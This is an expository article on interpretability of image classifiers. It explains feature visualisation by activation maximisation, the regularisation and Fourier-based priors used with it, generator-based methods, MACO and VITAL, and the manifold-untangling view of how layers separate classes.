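# Feature visualisation and manifold untangling in neural networks

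## What units and layers are, and two ways of picturing them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants used in those steps, often millions of them. The trained network may name objects very well, but to a human reader its inner workings are still an enormous list of numbers. Feature visualisation and manifold untangling are two ways of picturing what these numbers do. In feature visualisation, researchers compute an image that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly. Manifold untangling describes geometrically how successive parts of a network transform a whole collection of inputs, with each step deforming the data a little until the categories are separated.

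### Units, channels and layers

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. With v for the weights, b for the bias and ρ for the function, its output is

y = ρ(v · x + b).

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero: ρ(a) = max(0, a). Another choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

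Tomasi (2021), in the lecture notes *Deep Convolutional Neural Nets*, treats the unit as a template matcher. Among inputs of equal length, v · x is largest when x points the same way as the weight vector v, so the weights act as a pattern and v · x measures how well the input matches it. The bias sets the threshold this score must pass before a ReLU unit outputs anything but zero. If a unit takes pixels directly as input, printing its weights as an image shows the pattern. A deeper unit weighs the outputs of other units, so its weights do not form an image. Feature visualisation exists largely to provide a picture of what these deeper units match.

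The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. (Tomasi keeps that word for the total before the nonlinearity, but papers on interpreting networks commonly use it for the output.)

A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs, and a network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which many units share one small template. Tomasi gives the example of finding every drumbeat in a sound clip of 100 samples by comparing a template 25 samples long with the clip at each of the 76 positions where it fits. This amounts to 76 units with identical weights, each receiving a different stretch of the clip. In an image the template slides both across and down, producing a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how well the pattern matches at each position. Course slides from the University of Washington give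 a typical example, in which six templates of 5 by 5 pixels, passed over a colour image of 32 by 32, produce six channels of 28 by 28. Each channel holds 784 numbers, which researchers usually average when they want to treat the channel as a single unit.

The last layer of a classifier has one output per class. A function called softmax converts these outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer.

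### One column or all the rows

Suppose a layer has 500 units. For one photograph it outputs 500 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 500 axes, one per unit. The point is the layer's representation of the photograph, and the space is the layer's activation space. Nobody can visualise 500 dimensions, but distances, angles and flat surfaces are exactly defined there. The raw image is also a point, in a space with one axis per pixel, so a grey picture of 120 by 120 pixels lies in a space of 14,400 dimensions.

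We can run a thousand photographs through the layer and record the results in a table, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. Asking what a particular unit responds to means asking which photographs have high numbers in its column and what they have in common. The natural answer is an image, either a real photograph with one of the highest numbers in the column (a dataset example) or a computed one.

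Asking what the layer does to the dataset means asking about all the rows at once, such as whether the cats lie close together, whether a gap separates them from the dogs, and whether that gap was there one layer earlier. The natural way to answer is to draw points, curves and surfaces, usually reduced to two or three dimensions to fit on a page. Both kinds of picture leave out most of the table. An image of what excites one unit omits the other 499, and a map of the rows doesn't show what the photographs look like.

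### Preferred stimuli, from cats to computed images

The one-unit question comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single brain cells of anaesthetised cats while showing them patterns of light on a screen. For one common type of cell, the most effective stationary pattern was a long, narrow slit of light at a particular angle. Turning the slit slightly usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Another cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and the experimenters tried many shapes before finding that it responded to a horizontal slit. This method can only find the best stimulus among those the experimenters think to try.

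An experimenter can read every weight in an artificial network, and so need not guess which inputs a unit prefers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea from Hubel and Wiesel's preferred stimuli to images computed from scratch, which they credit to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that a unit responds to most by gradient ascent, changing the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the activation, instead of looking through a collection of inputs. They worked with small images, handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural scenes, and expected the method to have limits, as the study of single neurons in the brain does.

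Later versions produced much richer images. Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), applied the idea to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection. Google Research's blog post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

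The same article describes a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is called polysemantic, and no single image can represent it. Olah and colleagues concluded that units may be the wrong things to name, and turned to directions in activation space, which correspond to combinations of units. They found that randomly chosen directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than single units do, but this didn't settle how to choose the interpretable ones. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find them automatically. An autoencoder is a network trained to encode its input and then reconstruct it approximately. A sparse autoencoder used for interpretability takes a layer's activations and reconstructs them as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, typically with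 many more directions than the layer has units. Training keeps nearly all the weights at zero for any given input. Researchers hope that a direction used only rarely will represent a single feature.

### Data as curved surfaces

The whole-layer question starts from the idea that related pictures can lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A photograph of a face against a plain background is one point in pixel space. As the head turns from left to right, the point moves along a curve. If the head also nods, the possible pictures form a two-dimensional surface. Pixel space may have 14,400 dimensions, but two numbers, the angles of turn and nod, are enough to locate a picture on that surface.

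Such a smooth curved set is called a manifold, and the manifold hypothesis is that real data generally form such sets. Narayanan's version, in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, is that the process generating the data has few degrees of freedom, so the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a textbook chapter, supports the hypothesis by noting that choosing each pixel's brightness at random is very unlikely to produce anything like a natural image. This shows that natural images occupy a small part of pixel space, but not that the part is smooth, for which the turning head is better evidence.

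These surfaces bend, and a strip of three pixels shows why. When a bright spot slides along the strip, the picture changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between the first and last pictures is (½, 0, ½), which has two dim spots, so a single sliding spot can't produce it. Even simple sideways movement therefore traces a bent path in pixel space.

This literature uses the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematics does, where it means a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, note that measured neural data often don't meet the strict definition, because the measurements are noisy and the samples sparse. Researchers often have a cloud of points and presume there is a surface underneath. Photographs of dogs, across breeds and viewing angles, form a "dog manifold" only in this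 looser sense. *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis* argues from measurements on image datasets that the data lie on several separate manifolds of differing dimension rather than a single one.

### Flat boundaries

Two classes of points in the plane are linearly separable if a straight line can divide the plane so that each class lies entirely on its own side. In three dimensions the line is replaced by a plane, and in higher dimensions by a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space.

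The corners of a square give the standard example of two classes that no line can separate. Class A contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any line corresponds to a score px + qy + c that is positive on one side and negative on the other. The scores of the two A points add up to p + q + 2c, and so do the scores of the two B points. If a line separated the classes, one total would be positive and the other negative, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

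Adding a coordinate can make the classes separable. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, give the example of two concentric circles, one per class. No line separates them, but if we give each point a height equal to its squared distance from the centre, a horizontal plane does. For the square, a single ReLU unit can supply the extra coordinate, h = max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Then x + y − 2h is 0 for both A points and 1 for both B points, so the flat boundary x + y − 2h = ½ separates the classes.

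A classifier's last layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries. Each class score is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the boundary where the "cat" and "dog" scores are equal is a hyperplane. Softmax doesn't move this boundary because it preserves the order of the scores. If the classes are still intertwined when they reach the last layer, no choice of final weights will classify every example correctly, so earlier layers must perform the nonlinear transformations needed to separate them.

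DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, described the problem of vision in the primate brain in these terms. They imagined a world containing two faces, Joe's and Sam's. In the signals leaving the eye, the two face manifolds do not touch, but they are crumpled together like two sheets of paper, and no hyperplane can separate them. The signals contain all the information needed to tell Joe from Sam, but in a format that a simple decision rule cannot use. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that successive visual areas of the brain flatten and separate the manifolds, a process they called untangling.

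Some of their evidence came from an experiment by DiCarlo's group, in which linear classifiers could read an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of this pathway, even as the object's position and size changed. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size modelled on V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The well-known drawings of tangled and untangled faces, however, come entirely from simulated neurons. DiCarlo and Cox assigned the inferotemporal responses by hand, since nobody then knew how to compute them from real images, so the drawings illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it.

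Simulations by DiCarlo and Cox show that someone who examines neurons one at a time could easily undervalue what they do together. They built two artificial populations that separate Joe from Sam equally well. In the first, every neuron ignores pose completely, which shrinks each face's manifold to a point. In the second, every neuron tolerates only modest changes of pose and looks like a poor face detector when studied alone, yet together the neurons lay the manifolds out flat and keep the pose readable. Researchers later measured separation with manifold capacity, which is how many classes a layer can hold, relative to its number of units, while flat boundaries still divide them.

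### When a picture misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour. By that standard, a clear-looking picture is misleading if people who rely on it make wrong predictions. Clarity alone is weak evidence that a picture can be trusted, because researchers adjust their procedures according to how the images look to people, as Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* observes. Geirhos and colleagues found channels in a standard image classifier that stay at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. Feature visualisation produces patterns for these silent channels that look as ordinary as those for any other channel, so a viewer would expect photographs containing such a pattern to activate the channel.

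Drawings of a layer's geometry can mislead in the same way. DiCarlo and Cox show five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space, drawn from several angles in three dimensions. From one angle the red surface seems mixed up with the others, and a viewer would predict that no linear classifier could pick it out, but a drawing of the same points from another angle shows it clearly separated from the rest.

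## Computing the image that most activates a unit

Activation maximisation needs only a trained network and a way of computing gradients. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

### Climbing the gradient

The search begins with random noise. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel's value at random between 0 and 1. Running the network on this image gives a(x), the activation of the chosen unit. The next thing to compute is the gradient ∂a/∂x, a list with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, produces the whole list in one pass backwards through the layers. Every pixel then changes in proportion to its gradient, so the new image x′ is

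x′ = x + ε ∂a/∂x,

where ε is a small step size. The new image goes through the network, a new gradient comes back, and the cycle repeats until the activation has almost stopped rising or a set number of steps has run out.

This rule alone would often push pixel values up without end, because in many networks a higher-contrast version of the same image gives a higher activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step, so that its length as a vector matched the average length of the training examples. Most later work subtracts a penalty R(x), the regularisation term, which is large for images the researcher wants to avoid. The search is then for the image x that maximises

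a(x) − R(x),

and each step follows the gradient of a(x) uphill and the gradient of R(x) downhill. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, use a more flexible version, x′ = r(x + ε ∂a/∂x), in which r is any operation that makes an image slightly more acceptable, such as a light blur.

Gradient ascent stops at a local peak, where every small change lowers the objective, but a higher peak may exist elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues tested this by starting from nine different noise images per unit, and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from and not its neighbours. Both results came from small images. When they moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on a single pattern.

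### A unit with two inputs

A unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and no bias or nonlinearity has activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ and gradient (3, 4) at every input. If the input must have length 1, the activation equals the length of the weight vector, which is 5, times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector. This is largest when the angle is zero, so the best input is the weight vector scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For a unit connected directly to the pixels, activation maximisation therefore produces the same template as displaying the unit's weights as an image.

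The algorithm approaches this answer quickly. From (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two rounds raise it to 4.56 and then 4.80.

We can penalise the input's squared length instead of fixing its length. The maximum of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²) is at (3, 4)/(2λ), which is (0.6, 0.8) again when λ is 2.5. Halving λ doubles the input's length without changing its direction, so for a linear unit λ affects only the contrast of the image. In a deep network, the unit's gradient depends on the image, so λ can also change what the image shows.

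Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this squared-length penalty, known as an L2 penalty, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet categories. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise, maximised the score of one category, and added the average training image to the result. Each picture combines several aspects of its category. Yosinski and colleagues later described such images as only slightly discernible.

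### Choosing what to maximise

The target a(x) can be any number that the network computes, and different targets give different pictures of the same layer.

A single neuron at one position in a convolutional layer depends only on a patch of the image. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that patch is 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 163 pixels wide in the fifth convolutional layer. The gradient is zero outside the patch, so optimisation changes only the pixels inside it. Maximising a whole channel means maximising the sum of its responses at all positions, so the preferred pattern appears across the entire image, often repeated. *Feature Visualization* uses a channel as the target for most of its pictures. Google's DeepDream images instead maximise the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

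For a category such as "cat", the target can be the class score, which is the output before softmax, or the probability that softmax computes from all the scores. The probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a network has only two classes, with a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Lowering the dog score to −3 raises that probability to 0.993 without making the image any more like a cat. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the score, and found that maximising the probability gave less striking pictures.

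Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the trouble with probabilities lies in the optimisation instead. If s is the probability of the target class, the gradient of s contains s itself as a factor. With 1,000 classes and a noise image that favours none of them, s is about 0.001, so the search barely moves. The gradient of log s lacks this factor:

∂ log s/∂x = ∂a/∂x − Σ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x,

where the sum runs over all classes j, each weighted by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues report good results with this target. Olah and colleagues tried a similar reformulation and saw no improvement over plain probabilities. The two experiences may not conflict, because the good results came from a system that also used a learned model of natural images, which would have ruled out many of the bad solutions.

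The choice matters even when both targets can be optimised well. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the animals look alike. Maximising the log-probability penalises features that the two share, so the resulting image tends to show what distinguishes a hartebeest from other classes. The score is therefore the better target for finding out what excites the unit, and the log-probability is better for finding out what would make the network choose this label over another.

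The target can also be a direction in activation space. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, write the target as d · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the layer's representation of the image and d is a list of weights, one per unit. If d has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the target is one unit; otherwise it is a combination of units. When Olah and colleagues added a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, the resulting image was a black-and-white mosaic. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method that identifies the neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then computes one image that maximises their total activation to show what drove the decision.

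### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

On a modern image classifier, the basic algorithm usually produces an unrecognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an example that started as noise and ended as brightly coloured noise, but the network classifies it as a bell pepper.

The reason is partly the number of pixels. Suppose a linear unit receives an image of 100 by 100 pixels and has 10,000 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Brightening each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening the others by the same amount raises the activation by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per pixel, or 10 in total. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, which is hard to see. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the activation by only about 0.1.

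This is the two-input example with more dimensions. The weight vector has length 10 and the change to the image has length 1. They point the same way, so the activation rises by the product of their lengths, which is 10. Gradient ascent finds this pattern at once, because the gradient of a linear unit is its weight vector.

Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but they can behave almost linearly for small changes to an image. Yosinski and colleagues cite work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that attributes the abundance of strange, highly activating images to this near-linearity. The same mechanism produces adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change the network's answer. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus and increases the network's score for "ostrich", it can end at a picture that still looks like the bus but is labelled an ostrich by the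 network. Feature visualisation without constraints uses the same calculation with a different starting image.

Neighbouring pixels in the noise differ sharply, and the sum over pixels doesn't explain why. Olah and colleagues attribute much of this fine-grained pattern to layers that skip positions. AlexNet's first layer, for instance, moves its 11-pixel template 4 pixels at a time, so along each axis some pixels fall under three placements of the template and others under only two. The gradient adds up contributions from all the placements, so it tends to be stronger in a regular grid of pixels, and repeated steps add this grid to the image.

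Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the broadest edge patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest averaged 5.4. The connections from the fine-detail filters may therefore need larger weights to have a comparable influence on the next layer. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights, which would give fine detail a disproportionately large share of the gradient. Both effects could be at work.

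The noise activates the unit more than anything recognisable does, so one could object to constraining the search to exclude it. Mahendran and Vedaldi reply that a classifier is trained and used on natural images, so its behaviour on other inputs is of comparatively little interest. That is reasonable for someone explaining the network's ordinary decisions, but not for someone worried about attacks on it. With constraints, the search also finds an input that activates the unit strongly and fits the researcher's idea of a reasonable image, rather than the input that activates it most.

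### Penalties on fine detail

A direct way to suppress noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual measure is total variation. For a grey image, let h be the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and k the difference between it and the pixel below. The penalty is the sum over all pixels of

(h² + k²)^(β/2),

where the exponent β is usually 1 or 2. In a row of 100 pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 there are 99 jumps, so the penalty is 99. A row that is black on the left and white on the right has one jump and a penalty of 1.

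Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the exponent β affects how the image looks. With β = 1, a gradual rise from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps adds as much to the penalty as a single jump, so the penalty allows abrupt changes as long as they are few. It tends to produce flat patches with sharp borders, and in their experiments it also left isolated spikes. With β = 2, the gradual rise adds only 0.1, while the jump still adds 1. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

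Blurring the image slightly between steps has much the same effect, because it weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. Both blurring and the penalty suppress real detail along with noise, including the sharp edges, fur and thin stripes that some units respond to. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its strong edges, reduces the problem a little.

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. One shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another sets the faintest pixels to zero. The last estimates how much each pixel contributes to the activation by multiplying its value by its gradient. It then sets the pixels that contribute least to zero. The two operations that set pixels to zero remove background clutter, which appears because every pixel otherwise drifts towards some pattern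 that raises the unit's activation at least slightly. They also make a blank background likely even if the unit responds to backgrounds.

Yosinski and colleagues set the strengths of these operations by generating 300 random combinations, looking at the results, and keeping four. They show all four for the "gorilla" output. Some of the images show broad shapes and others fine detail, and some fill the frame while others contain only sparse outlines. The network and the unit were the same each time, so the difference in style comes from the settings. Yosinski and colleagues recommend viewing the four together, which seems wise because a reader who saw only one could easily mistake its style for a property of the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more generally that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network.

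### Random shifts, rotations and changes of size

Another remedy is to favour images that still activate the unit after small disturbances, without directly constraining their content. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels in a random direction, which is known as jitter, and computes the gradient for the shifted version. Over many steps, this amounts to maximising the average activation over all possible shifts.

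To see why this works, suppose the weights in the 10,000-pixel example alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, like a chessboard. The matching pattern of light and dark adds 10 to the activation. If the image shifts one pixel sideways, the brightened pixels fall on negative weights and the darkened ones on positive weights, so the pattern subtracts about 10 instead. Averaged over random shifts, it adds nothing to the activation, and the search does not favour it. By contrast, a one-pixel shift hardly changes a stripe 30 pixels wide.

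How much jitter helps depends on the other techniques used with it. Mahendran and Vedaldi report larger and crisper shapes for AlexNet's "tree frog" output when they add jitter. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports fairly good pictures from total variation alone, with no visible gain from jitter. That study used 100 rounds of smoothing per gradient ascent step, which may have left little noise for jitter to remove.

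Random rotation and rescaling extend the idea, but they have the same kind of drawback as the smoothing penalties. If an artificial unit responded to as narrow a range of angles as Hubel and Wiesel's cells, an image optimised under random rotations would have to compromise between angles, and could make the unit's range look wider than it is.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that differ in spacing and direction. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into coefficients that give the strength of each wave, and the inverse transform converts them back. Olah and colleagues run gradient ascent on the coefficients and rescale them because broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural images.

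The rescaling is what suppresses noise. Take a wave that repeats f times across the image, store its coefficient as c, and let its actual strength in the image be c/f. If strengthening the wave raises the activation at a rate g, then raising c does so at the smaller rate g/f. A gradient step therefore changes c by εg/f, and changes the wave in the image by εg/f². For equal g, a wave with 100 repeats grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one. (Olah and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that evens out the step sizes between coefficients, which would cut this ratio to about 100.)

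Unlike a penalty, this change of coordinates leaves the peaks of the objective where they were. It changes the route the search takes, so the search may arrive at a different peak. Olah and colleagues couldn't determine whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving when given exponentially more steps, which suggests that the method works partly by speeding up the search. But the rescaling also seems to reduce fine patterns even when every other constraint is off.

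Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and chose colour coordinates that remove it. This builds some of the statistics of real photographs into the search, although far less than methods that use a trained model of natural images.

Their full method combines these coordinates with random transformations. Each image takes 2,560 steps. At every step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding.

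### The layers of GoogLeNet, and the method today

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this recipe in 2017 to produce pictures for every channel in the main layers of GoogLeNet. The progression from edges to parts of objects comes from these pictures, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* traces it in more detail. The first layer it covers, 3a, already contains textures. Each neuron there receives only a small patch of the image, so the channel pictures are tilings of small motifs. The textures in 3b are more complex but still local. Layer 4a follows a step that shrinks the grid of positions, and its features are markedly more complex, with units for bookshelves, dogs' eyes, text and birds.

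Part of this progression follows from the architecture, since a unit that receives a patch a few pixels wide cannot respond to a whole dog, whatever the training data. But the architecture does not determine which larger patterns units in later layers respond to, so the pictures are more informative for those layers. Yosinski and colleagues found units that respond to faces and to text in a network similar to AlexNet, though neither is a category in its training set.

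Researchers still use the method, now often to check the features that a sparse autoencoder has found. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on a small image classifier and maximised a feature that was active for golf balls. The search used an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations, and went from noise to circular shapes and then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. Flovik then tested the interpretation by changing the classifier's weights to strengthen the feature. This switched the label of a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball from church to golf ball. The test is better evidence than the picture alone because it shows that the feature affects decisions about golf balls.

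In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used activation maximisation on microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. They wanted to know which cell structures their autoencoder's features detect. Some of the computed images show mitochondria and lysosomes, two kinds of small cell structure, clustered around the nucleus. For each feature they tried 48 combinations of Fourier scaling, jitter and starting noise, which guards against reading too much into one setting. They also penalised bright pixels to encourage dark backgrounds like those of the real microscope images, so the dark backgrounds in the computed images are not evidence of what the features respond to.

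## Keeping computed images close to natural ones

Suppose a classifier has a unit for lawn mowers, and a researcher wants to know whether the unit also responds to grass. Unconstrained activation maximisation usually produces noise, which doesn't answer the question. Restricting the search to realistic photographs makes the image readable, but it may show grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on lawns. In that case, the grass comes from the natural-image prior (the assumption about what real images look like), and the unit may not need it to activate.

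Smoothness penalties are weak priors that rule out noise but contain no information about objects. Later methods use more information from real photographs. Papers evaluate these methods with realism metrics, which compare the computed images with photographs, and faithfulness metrics, which mostly check whether the network responds to an image as intended. A faithful image must pass that check, but passing doesn't show that everything in the image contributes to the response, since the lawn mower unit might respond just as strongly without the grass.

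### Generator networks

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator as their prior. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Theirs had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. It was trained alongside a second network that learned to distinguish the reconstructions from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realistic output.

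The search adjusts the code y instead of the pixels. If G(y) is the image that the generator makes from y, the search maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where a is the unit's activation and λ is a small constant. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. However far the search goes, it can only reach images that the generator is able to draw.

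The resulting images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones did. Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye, without a numerical comparison, and chose their settings for image quality. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable the image was.

They tested whether the pictures reflected the unit or the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. In the altered classes they shuffled the quarters of every photograph, swapped its colour channels, or blurred it. The generator had been trained only on normal photographs, yet the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. This is a good test of faithfulness because the right answer was known in advance. It shows that the generator can produce unnatural images when those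 activate a unit strongly, but it doesn't rule out the generator adding details that have no effect on the unit, as may be the case with grass for the lawn mower unit.

The lawn mower example comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who argue that grass in a computed image makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference is weaker when the generator was trained on photographs of mowers on lawns. The choice of generator also affects how clear the images are. Image quality fell when they used the CaffeNet generator to visualise GoogLeNet and fell further with ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, so a poor image may reflect a mismatch between the generator and the classifier.

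### Fixing the strength of every wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can separate a learned generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, takes only one set of averages from real photographs.

Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Changing the phase moves the crests without strengthening the wave. A sharp edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. The Fourier method that Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017 adjusts magnitudes and phases together. Fel and colleagues found that, on newer classifiers such as the vision transformer (ViT), this method produces images with much more energy in fine waves than photographs have.

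MACO sets each magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. With r for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, the image is

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

and the search looks for the φ that gives the highest activation, averaged over random crops and added noise. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for a separate penalty.

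The prior is weak. Random phases with these magnitudes give a cloudy texture, so any recognisable shape has to come from the search. But the prior still rules out some images, such as those with more fine stripes than the average photograph contains, even if a unit responds best to fine stripes across the whole picture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, and that a realistic image need not explain the network.

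Three metrics compare MACO with the Fourier method on 500 ImageNet classes. The first measures how far each image lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. For ViT, this distance was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the Fourier method. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of two sets of images as represented by an image network. It was 242 with MACO and 258 with the Fourier method. Lower scores on both metrics indicate more realistic images. The third is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the computed images. When the images came from a ResNet, the classifier VGG16 labelled 90 per cent of the MACO images correctly, against 20 per cent of the Fourier images. This metric tests whether images are recognisable in general, so an image that captured a peculiarity of the original network would score badly.

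In another experiment, Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off directly on FlexiViT, a ViT variant. When they removed the random crops and the noise, the network responded more strongly, raising the class score from 5.05 to 11.7, but the distance from real images also rose, from 618 to 707.

### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image that produces the same mixture of activations inside the network as a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

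VITAL compares activations channel by channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its sorted activations, averaged over the references, are 0, 1, 2 and 6. A computed image gives 5, 1, 4 and 0 at the four positions. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so 5 goes with 6, 4 with 2, 1 with 1 and 0 with 0. The mean squared difference is (1 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25, and gradient descent on the pixels reduces it. An image with the same pattern everywhere might give 6 at all four positions. Ordinary activation maximisation would favour that image, but here its penalty is (0 + 16 + 25 + 36)/4 = 19.25. The larger penalty discourages the repeated motifs that fill many feature visualisations.

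Sorting discards position, so the penalty controls how much of each pattern appears but not where it appears. This probably explains some of the failures that Görgün and colleagues report, such as a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and muddled pictures of complex scenes.

The reference images also contain things the unit ignores. Many of the patches that most activate a unit for birds' beaks may contain grass, and copying every activation would copy the grass too. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit, dividing its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. For one unit that detects ears, an earlier channel responds strongly to the background but receives little relevance, so the background has little influence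 on the final image.

Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance scores on class outputs. With the scores, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, while the image made without them showed a whole mushroom. They describe this as a choice between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, and they leave the scores out of their standard class images.

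Class pictures for ResNet50 were tested with three automatic metrics. The last column uses CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines a high class score with statistics of real activations.

| Method | ResNet50 gives the intended label | FID (lower is more realistic) | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
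| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |

The first column is a basic test of faithfulness, which the Fourier method and MACO often fail even though they maximise the class score. FID measures realism, but it favours VITAL because VITAL copies the activations of real images. The CLIP test is more independent. CLIP recognises VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs, which it recognises 69.1 per cent of the time. DeepInversion does best on the first two metrics but much worse on the third, so one metric is not enough.

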